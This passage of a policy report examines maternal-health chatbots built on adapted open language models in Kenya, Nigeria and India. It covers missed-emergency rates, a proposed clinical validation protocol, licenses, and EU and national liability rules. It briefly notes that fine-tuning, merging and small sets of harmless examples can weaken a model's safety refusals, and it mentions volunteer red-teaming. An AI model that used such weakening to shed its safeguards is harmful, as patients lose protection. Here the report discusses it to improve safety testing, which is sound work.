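The model behind the replies may also have changed. In its entry on MIT Solve, a competition for social projects, Jacaranda describes PROMPTS as running on "Gemma-based infrastructure". Replacing Llama with Gemma would change the model's refusals, confidence and knowledge of Swahili, so earlier test results would no longer apply.

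### The missing error rate

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher who spoke to NPR, asked what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine. There seem to be no public statistics on how often this happens in PROMPTS.

The published success rates measure how many women went to hospital. Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023) cites Jacaranda's figure that 85% of mothers in the cases it identified did so. A funder's page, AI4D's *PROMPTS*, gives a figure of 90% for high-risk cases. If these rates count only the women whose messages the system flagged, they don't show how many emergencies the screening missed, and would be the same whether it missed ten a day or 500.

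The technical papers don't report what share of urgent messages the program catches either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the program's precision for bleeding was 78%, meaning that 78% of the messages it labeled as bleeding were about bleeding, but the paper doesn't give the recall. *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023), which Jacaranda submitted to a UN telecommunications group, reports a recall of 84% for a later version, but this is an average over 58 subjects, most of them not urgent.

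Jacaranda could estimate how many urgent messages the program misses by having clinicians read a random sample of those it classed as routine. If 1% of all messages classed as routine were urgent, the program would be missing about 140 a day.

### What the Kenyan trial measured

PROMPTS is one of the few health chatbots that have been tested in a large randomized trial. Vatsa and colleagues, who included Jacaranda staff, recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. The researchers invited women at half of the facilities to join PROMPTS, and about 85% of those invited did.

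Women at those facilities later scored higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care and newborn care. The differences were 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effects are small, but the service is cheap per woman reached. Women at the other facilities could also sign up on their own, which would have narrowed the gap.

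The trial found no significant effect on seeking care for danger signs, the outcome closest to emergencies. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or about as large as the trial's other effects. *Impact of a long-term mentorship program for childbirth providers*, a companion paper, later stated that PROMPTS had no effect on such care seeking, a stronger claim than the data support.

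The women reported their own behavior, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health. It also ended in August 2022, before Jacaranda used a language model to write replies. The helpdesk already automated about 86% of replies at that time, but those were approved texts. The trial is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole in 2022, but provides almost no evidence about UlizaMama's medical accuracy.

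### The move to Hausa and Twi

Jacaranda Health first built its open model, UlizaLlama, for Swahili and later extended it to Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu (*Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages*). The team trained Llama 3 further on each language, merged the results and fine-tuned the merged model. This process includes most of the steps that can weaken safety training.

PROMPTS was piloted in Ghana in 2023 and 2024. Future of Good's *From training rooms to text messages* reports that more than a thousand women enrolled and that the service used English and Twi. In Nigeria, the nonprofit eHealth Africa launched PROMPTS with Jacaranda in Kano State on March 17, 2026, in Hausa and English, aiming to reach 25,000 mothers (eHealth Africa, 2026).

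Besides translating the content, the partners aligned the Nigerian version with national clinical protocols, and Jacaranda's technology director told NPR that advice on food has to suit each country. The aims listed in Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda partners with eHealth Africa to expand lifesaving PROMPTS support* are to adapt the service and measure how many mothers join and use it. These are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't include measuring missed emergencies, and there seem to be no public error rates for urgency screening in Hausa or Twi.

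Kenyan results can't substitute for those rates, because the Kenyan program was trained on more than 100,000 labeled messages in Swahili and English, and a new service in Hausa has far fewer or none. The stakes in Nigeria are also higher. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which describes an offline maternal-health assistant for Nigeria, cites a UN estimate of 75,000 maternal deaths there in 2023, more than a quarter of the world's total.

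### A closed model with clinicians' rules in India

Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp in India, has published the kind of error rate that PROMPTS lacks. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, rather than an adapted open model. The model advises the nurses and never writes to patients.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested three main versions of a triage system on 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. In the original version, Gemini read a translated message and a list of danger signs, then decided whether the message described an emergency. In the second, the team replaced the list with detailed rules from its clinicians. For example, a baby moving less than usual is an emergency from the fourth month of pregnancy but not before.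 In the third, Gemini only picked out the symptoms and the stage of pregnancy, and an ordinary program applied the rules.

The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Gemini with clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Gemini finds symptoms, a program applies the rules | 119 | 28 | 73 |

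The original version, which was already in use, missed 44% of the emergencies. Writing down the rules that clinicians already followed fixed more than half of those misses without any training. The last two versions are too close to rank, but Noora chose the third because staff can trace each mistake to its cause. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman whose blood pressure had risen to 167, because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians can fix this by widening the rule themselves, without an engineer.

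The chosen version still missed 19% of emergencies, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 26%. Results for individual languages are much less certain because the test had only 13 emergencies in Kannada and 11 in Punjabi. The team left Odia out of the comparison because it had only eight.

Noora put the new version into service in June 2026. By the time of the paper, it had sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The rate may have been lower because the test messages were harder than usual, but Jagga and colleagues also point out that busy nurses make mistakes when correcting labels, so some false alarms may have gone unmarked. Such mistakes also make it less reassuring that nurses reported no increase in missed emergencies, since they could report only the ones they noticed.

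A randomized trial of the whole WhatsApp service is still to come. Until then, nobody knows how much the better screening improves patients' health.

A second Indian project also limits what the language model decides. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that checks for emergencies before the model generates any text and answers them with replies that experts wrote in advance. A team with an adapted open model could easily copy this design. It would guarantee the wording of urgent advice, but only for emergencies the system recognizes.

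Services that run on the phone itself have fewer protections. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that looks up medical documents on the device, and the Nigerian offline assistant answers mothers' questions the same way. Both need open models to work offline, and no nurse can see urgent messages as they come in. The midwives in Zanzibar can recognize some of the model's mistakes, but a mother using the Nigerian assistant alone may not, so models that run offline for patients need the strictest testing.

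### A validation protocol for a small team

These services suggest a protocol that a small team could carry out in a few weeks.

Testers should start with the national treatment guidelines now in force and record the edition. Clinicians who speak the language and work in the area should turn the guidelines into a list of danger signs, the action each one requires, and the place where a patient can actually get care. Where the guidelines vary with the patient's situation, the rules should too, as Noora's do with the stage of pregnancy.

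The next step is to collect real messages, with consent, as people type them, including spelling mistakes, borrowed words and mixed languages. Khullar and colleagues told their models to choose "emergency" when in doubt, but even the strongest ones classified many real emergencies as too vague to judge. Clean, translated test questions would hide that problem. The set also needs leading questions and plenty of ordinary ones, so that the team can count false alarms and needless refusals.

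Two clinicians should label each message independently, and a senior colleague should settle disagreements. Noora's two clinicians agreed on only 83% of messages, even with a shared protocol. When labeling the model's answers, the clinicians should record dangerous advice, missed referrals and unreadable text separately, because the raters in the Hausa study agreed poorly on a single harm label.

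The team should set its pass mark before it sees any results. *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* defined in advance how accurate a model had to be for clinical use, and its own model fell short. Without that threshold, the paper could easily have presented the same scores as progress.

The test has to use exactly what patients will use, meaning the compressed file, the final prompt, the same temperature and any translator or guard. If possible, the team should give the same questions to the original model and hide from the clinicians which model wrote each answer. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, where licensed Nigerian physicians compared two Nigerian models adapted from Llama 3.1 8B with the original Llama. Blinding was particularly important because six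 of the authors are affiliated with HelpMum, which developed the models.

Ratings of written answers can't show whether a patient had malaria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a model's advice to health workers at two Nigerian clinics. This is too expensive to repeat for every update, but a team with the budget could find it worth doing once before a service expands.

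### How many emergencies a test needs

A test with too few emergencies can make a dangerous system look perfect. If a system misses a share m of all emergencies, the chance that it catches every one of n test emergencies is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is below m, a team needs enough emergencies to push that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m

For a limit of 5%, this gives 59 emergencies with no misses. If the team wants to allow one miss, it needs 93.

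| Highest acceptable share missed | Emergencies needed, no misses allowed | Emergencies needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each language separately. Even if the system had caught all 13 of Noora's Kannada emergencies, that would show only that it misses fewer than 21% of Kannada emergencies in general. The team must also fix the number of emergencies in advance, because adding more until the system passes would invalidate the test. If two clinicians disagree about one message in six, a 1% target for missed emergencies makes sense only for emergencies that both of them recognized.

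The test emergencies can't all come from messages that the system flagged, since it already catches those. Clinicians can find others by reading messages from before the system was in use, or by reading every message that arrives during a trial period. If 5% of messages are emergencies, they would have to read about 1,200 to find 59.

This is feasible even for a pilot. If the 25,000 mothers in Kano write as often as Kenyan users do, they will send about 540 questions a day, so clinicians would have 1,200 to read in less than three days. At one minute per question, two clinicians who each read all 1,200 would need about 20 hours apiece.

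Once the service is running, the team should regularly check a random sample of messages the system classed as routine. By the same formula, finding no emergencies among 598 such messages shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% are urgent. For a service the size of PROMPTS, that could still mean up to 70 missed emergencies a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about 14 a day, requires finding none among 2,995 messages, which would take 25 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

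The team should repeat the full test after every change to the model, the prompt, the compression or the translator. A closed model can also change when its provider retires a version, so a service like Noora's needs the same routine. Noora's clinicians have added 48 rules since June without rerunning the full evaluation. This saves money, but narrowing a rule to prevent false alarms can make it miss an emergency. Because a program applies the rules, the team could save the symptoms that Gemini found in the test messages and rerun only the rules, at almost no cost.

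Comparing only the totals before and after an update can miss new failures. If the old version caught 55 of 59 emergencies and the new one also catches 55, the new one may catch the four that were missed before but miss four others. Clinicians should read those four new misses before the update is released, because a woman with one of those symptoms would have received the right advice from the old version.

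## Who is responsible when an adapted model gives harmful advice

Even careful testing can't rule out harmful answers, so someone has to be responsible for those that reach patients. In a hypothetical case, a mother in Kano writes in Hausa that her three-year-old has malaria and has stopped drinking, and asks whether to use the chloroquine tablets she has at home. The chatbot replies in fluent Hausa that she should give the tablets and let the child rest. Both parts are wrong, because Nigeria's malaria guidelines rule out chloroquine and a child who can't drink needs urgent care.

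Several parties contributed to that answer. A developer such as Meta trained the original model, and a Nigerian company fine-tuned it on Hausa examples. A health nonprofit compressed the fine-tuned model and built the messaging service with a foundation's money and the health ministry's agreement. Nurses were on duty for urgent messages, but the screening program classified this one as routine.

### What each party can know, test and change

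| Party | Can know | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | How it trained the model | Hausa refusals and health answers before release | Later versions |
| Adapter | The parent model and the Hausa training data | The model before and after adaptation | The weights and the model card |
| Health organization | Users' messages and complaints | The finished service, including emergency screening | The prompt, rules and staffing, or whether to continue |
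| Funder | What its grantees report | Little directly, but it can pay for an outside test | The conditions of the grant |
| Ministry or regulator | National guidelines and reported incidents | Any evidence it has the power to demand | Whether the service may operate |
| Clinician | Messages that reach the nurses' queue | Individual answers | The advice to one patient |

Each party sees only part of the problem. Meta can't see what people ask a downloaded Llama model or how the model replies unless they send or publish that information, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Meta would learn about the chloroquine answer only if someone reported it. The nonprofit can read the answer but doesn't know whether Meta's training or the adapter's produced it. Clinicians may see neither the question nor the answer, because in a service like PROMPTS most routine replies probably go out before a nurse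 reads them.

Ready-made safety tests for low-resource languages are also scarce. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that 89.7% of the safety datasets included a language from the best-resourced class, but only 28.2% included one from class 2 and 7.7% one from class 0, the least-resourced. Chichewa appeared in a single dataset. The review excluded papers that covered only one language, and newer African benchmarks have since appeared, but most people adapting a model still can't download a suitable test.

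The nonprofit can narrow down the cause by sending the mother's question to the original model, the adapted model and the compressed copy inside the finished service. Answers vary by chance, so it should ask each version many times. Suppose the original recommends chloroquine in 20 of 100 tries, the adapted model in 60 and the finished service in 62. Compression and the prompt made little difference, but adaptation made a large one:

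share of the adapted model's wrong answers linked to adaptation = (60 − 20) / 60 = 67%

Even a clear result like this doesn't establish who is to blame. If most of the original model's other 80 answers were gibberish, the adapter made the model understandable in Hausa, and the dangerous advice became readable along with everything else. The adapter could fairly argue that it taught the model nothing about chloroquine. The nonprofit's screening program also failed to recognize an emergency, and comparing the models would not reveal that failure.

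### What the licenses require

Meta's and Google's terms for their open models leave nearly all the risk with users. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), users accept the model "as is" and are solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. They must also indemnify Meta, covering its costs if someone else brings a claim over how they used or distributed the model. If the mother's family sued Meta, the company could try to recover its costs from the adapter or the nonprofit.

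Meta's use policy for Llama 3 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* both prohibit the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of a profession, including medicine. This rule doesn't ban health services, but the nonprofit has to find out whether Nigerian law treats a chatbot's advice as medical practice.

Meta's model card for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* also lists use beyond the 12 supported languages as out of scope. Hausa is not one of the 12. Meta allows developers to fine-tune the model for other languages but holds them responsible for making that use safe.

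Google's terms vary by Gemma version. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma 3 and earlier models, users are solely responsible for the model's outputs, and Google excludes liability even for direct damages. Anyone who distributes an adapted version must pass on Google's use restrictions, including the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*'s ban on unlicensed medical practice. Unlike Meta's terms, these do not require users to indemnify the company.

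Google moved to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, with *Gemma 4* (2026). Apache has no list of prohibited uses, so the medical clause is gone and adapters have more freedom in how they use the model. Google still provides the model without a warranty and leaves users to judge whether it is suitable, so adapters get no help if its advice is wrong.

Google imposes stricter conditions on its open health models, which include MedGemma. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* require anyone who distributes a model or an adapted version to seek approval from the health regulator where the law calls for it. Users must cover Google's costs if their use of a model injures someone. They also may not use a model in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device, and Google can end the agreement if it thinks a regulator is likely to do so.

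Alibaba's terms for Qwen are changing. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down* reported that the largest open Qwen3.5 model came with an Apache 2.0 license. But in November, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest flagship closed. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that on December 4 the company released the weights of a smaller model meant for local use. Earlier, in August, The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to seek a share of large users' revenue from an upcoming model. A small health service would hardly count as a large user, but it should read the license for the exact version it downloads.

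These contracts mainly divide costs among the organizations that accept them. The mother didn't accept any of them, so they don't by themselves remove any claim she has under Nigerian law. But they make it harder for the nonprofit to share the cost of such a claim with Meta, especially since the Llama license sends disputes to California courts.

Some developers also leave safety testing to others. Sahabat-AI's developers assign it to users in their model cards, and Cohere Labs reports that the Aya 101 card left red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to the community. Seven volunteers red-teamed a newer Aya model, but they had to use whatever computers they could get, wait in long queues, and drop plans to cover several model families. When no one is required to test, the amount of testing depends on who has spare time and equipment.

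### When an adapter becomes a provider under EU law

The EU has some of the most detailed rules on responsibility for modified models, although they won't protect a mother in Nigeria. The rules can apply to a Nigerian company that offers its model in Europe as part of a commercial activity, for example by uploading it to a public repository.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale danger from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the total number of calculations)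 used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Adaptation doesn't usually change the number of parameters. If a team trains all of them, the ratio of adaptation compute to original training compute is therefore roughly the ratio of adaptation tokens to original training tokens.

| Model | Adaptation tokens | Original tokens | Share of original compute |
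|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 4 trillion | 0.05% |
| N-ATLaS, if its parent is Llama 3 8B | 0.39 billion | 15 trillion | 0.003% |
| Commission's threshold | | | 33.3% |

The Chichewa figure counts four passes over the raw text and one over the fine-tuning examples. The threshold is about 600 times as large, and the team would need to train on about 1.3 trillion tokens to reach it. The largest text collection in Zamir and colleagues' low-resource tier has 2 billion words, or about 6 billion tokens at three tokens per word, so the team would have to train on it more than 200 times.

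If the adapter can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ calculations for ordinary general-purpose models. The Chichewa adaptation used about 5 × 10¹⁹, which also falls short, by a factor of about 600. Some small parent models may be outside the rules too, because the Commission treats 10²³ calculations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By the same formula, the original training of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma took 9.6 × 10²², just below that figure.

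The threshold is a poor indicator of changes in safety behavior. The nine-language study showed that 1,000 harmless examples can greatly weaken a small model's refusals, and a merge can restore or remove refusals with almost no computation. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, and it expects more modifications to exceed it in future. But exceeding the threshold still won't show whether a model gives correct malaria advice.

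Even above the threshold, adapters of most models would only have to document their changes, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents these limits as a way to let developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

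Because of the exemptions for open-source models, developers may be entitled to more information when they adapt a model with a more restrictive license. To qualify for an exemption, a model's license must let people freely use, modify and share it, and the Commission rejects licenses with extra conditions for services above a certain number of users. Llama 3.2's license has such a condition, at 700 million monthly users, so Meta seems to owe developers who build on that model information about its capabilities and limits. Meta would have until August 2027 to provide it, because the model came out before the rules applied. Google could be exempt from this duty for Gemma 4, although it must publish basic information about capabilities and limits to qualify.

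Qwen's status could also depend on the license rather than the technology. Constantin (2026) argued this about one recent version in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*. If Alibaba's license required large users to share revenue, the Commission would probably treat the model as monetized and therefore not exempt.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. But according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects those to continue. The office is unlikely to contact a small developer that falls below the threshold.

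### Rules for medical software

Rules for medical products are more relevant to the mother's problem because they depend on what a product is for. Under the AI Act, medical devices with AI can face all the high-risk requirements, including risk management and human oversight. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that July's amendments delayed those requirements for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

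The provider sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In draft guidance from May 2026, the Commission said that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. A developer that promotes a Hausa assistant for every need could therefore have trouble denying that it was meant for health questions.

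Compensation falls under a separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it to others, can be liable as its manufacturer. A contract can't remove that liability to an injured person. The directive doesn't use the one-third threshold, so someone who adapts a model and has no provider duties under the AI Act could still have to pay for an injury. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

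In Nigeria, several agencies share responsibility. NAFDAC, the food and drug agency, regulates medical devices; the Medical and Dental Council licenses doctors; and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission enforces the 2023 data protection law. NAFDAC would be the obvious agency to examine the Kano chatbot if it accepts that the software is a medical device. A company that describes its product as general health information has a reason to argue that it is not.

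Kenya also divides oversight among several agencies. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices, a Digital Health Agency created by a 2023 law covers digital health systems, and the data protection commissioner oversees the handling of patients' messages. A service can follow the data rules and still miss emergencies, so approval from one agency doesn't replace a clinical test.

India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines address advice more directly by barring AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicines. AI can support a registered doctor, but the doctor must give the advice. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment has also counted as a medical device since April 2020, under the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation. Noora's arrangement, in which the model advises nurses and never writes to patients, is closer to what the telemedicine rule allows than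 a chatbot that answers mothers directly.

A strict rule on who may give advice is easy to understand and puts a person between the model and the patient. It works less well where the chatbot was built because there are too few doctors.

### Who should bear the duty

Control is an intuitive basis for responsibility, because people can prevent only the harm they have some power over. By that standard, original developers would bear more responsibility than their licenses assign them. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, cite results for Llama 2 before and after safety training. The pretrained model gave harmful answers 77.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. After Meta's safety training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The training helped far more in high-resource languages,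 and Meta chose which languages to concentrate on.

Lucas and colleagues also report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. Whoever adapts a model can add Hausa examples later, but usually can't repeat the developer's preference training at the same scale. The reward-model result comes mainly from one 2024 study, and Lucas and colleagues call for others to repeat it.

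However, the party with control often doesn't see the harmful advice. Meta controls the safety training but never sees the chloroquine answer, and the nonprofit that does see it may be unable to retrain the model. A rule that assigned responsibility only by control would also reward developers for giving control up. A developer can't easily withdraw weights it has released, so it would bear less responsibility than a company that runs the same model on its own servers.

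Another view is that whoever benefits should pay for the harm. Meta gains publicity from adaptation, since services that contain a Llama model must display "Built with Llama". Alibaba's planned revenue sharing would make its benefit easy to measure. This principle would move some of the cost from small teams to large companies. But it would excuse a nonprofit that earns nothing from its service, even if it was careless. It also has the uncomfortable implication that patients should pay, since they may benefit more than anyone else when the service works.

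A much simpler rule is to hold the last party to modify the model responsible. The mother would know whom to approach, and the EU's liability directive uses a version of this idea. But in the Kano case, the last modifier is the nonprofit that compressed the model, and it could have to pay for medical errors that came from earlier training. The rule could also discourage repairs, because a team that adds 500 safety examples would become responsible for the whole model, which it could avoid by deploying the model unchanged.

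In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input such as text and images, WHO recommends dividing duties among developers, governments and deployers. Developers should involve health workers and patients from an early stage. Governments should assign an agency to assess models for health care and require independent audits after large-scale release. Organizations that deploy a model should warn users about known risks and avoid settings it doesn't suit.

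Shared responsibility fits the facts best, because each party controls a different part of the outcome. But it could be the worst arrangement for the mother, because every party can blame another, and she would need technical evidence from all of them to show who failed.

One party could instead compensate her directly and then recover part of the cost from the others. The health organization is the best candidate, because it chose the model, can read the messages and can stop the service. But Llama's indemnity makes users cover Meta's costs, so cost sharing would require different contracts or a law that overrides the existing ones. A no-fault fund could compensate families without proof of blame, but contributions would have to depend on test results, or the fund would give nobody a reason to prevent further errors.

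The duty to test a model is easier to divide among the parties than the duty to compensate people for harm. The original developer could report safety results for each language it advertises. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* mentions support for more than 140 languages, and such results would make that broad claim much more useful to an adapter. The adapter could publish a comparison with the parent model, and the health organization could test the finished service. Lucas and colleagues want regulators to require separate results for each language, because a multilingual average can hide a failure in Hausa.

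### What heavy duties would cost a small team

If Nigeria required the nonprofit to obtain full medical-device approval and accept unlimited liability, the project might close. Mothers would then have no service or ask a general chatbot that nobody had tested for local medical use. This is a serious objection to strict rules, and it is strongest where the nearest clinic is far away.

But a service isn't necessarily better than none. The Kenyan trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, so developers can't assume that a chatbot helps in emergencies. A falsely reassured mother could also stay home when she would otherwise have gone to a clinic.

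The cost depends heavily on which duty the law imposes. A funder could cover the clinicians' time for the test protocol described earlier, even for a small pilot. Defending a lawsuit in California or going through a lengthy approval process would cost much more.

Regulators could also raise the requirements as a service grows. At the Kano pilot's estimated 540 questions a day, two nurses could read every reply before it went out, but checking every reply isn't feasible for a service the size of PROMPTS. A regulator could therefore allow a small pilot if nurses check every reply, then require strong test results before the service sends unchecked replies. Checking would delay replies, particularly at night, so urgent messages would still need a separate queue.

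### Letting communities define harm

Developers' lists of harmful content mostly reflect risks that developers recognize. Lucas and colleagues propose that the people affected help decide what counts as harm in their language. They would keep universal rules for extreme cases, such as weapons instructions, and let communities define local harms, such as caste slurs. They would also measure how often models refuse requests that a community considers legitimate.

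In the Kano case, Hausa-speaking mothers could tell testers which medicines families keep at home, how they describe a child who can't drink and what would prevent them from reaching a clinic. Community involvement can improve the questions in a medical test this way, but clinicians would still have to use the national guidelines to settle answers that mothers couldn't be expected to know, such as whether chloroquine still works.

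The direct cost would be manageable for a large developer. Paying 30 people to meet for two eight-hour days at $18 an hour, the rate SEA-Guard's annotators earned, would cost $8,640. Having two people check 500 test requests, with each spending two minutes per request, would add $600. The $9,240 total excludes travel, interpreters and clinicians' time. Lucas and colleagues suggest testing about 20 to 25 languages, which would cost roughly $185,000 to $231,000 at this rate. A small adapter might struggle to pay for even one language, so developers and funders are more realistic sources of money.

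Teams would also have continuing obligations to communities. Lucas and colleagues want communities to receive a share of the benefits and keep a say in how others use their data. A community could allow research but prohibit commercial use, or refuse to take part. If a team respected a refusal, it might have to use poorer data from elsewhere, or no model might be built for the language.

Communities also disagree among themselves. Religious leaders might want a chatbot to refuse questions about contraception that young women urgently need answered, and a government could claim to speak for a community to suppress information. Lucas and colleagues recognize the danger of censorship and cite at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation. But their universal rules on extreme harms wouldn't protect access to contraception advice. A health service would also need a list of medical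 questions the model must answer, based on national guidelines and checked with the women who use it.
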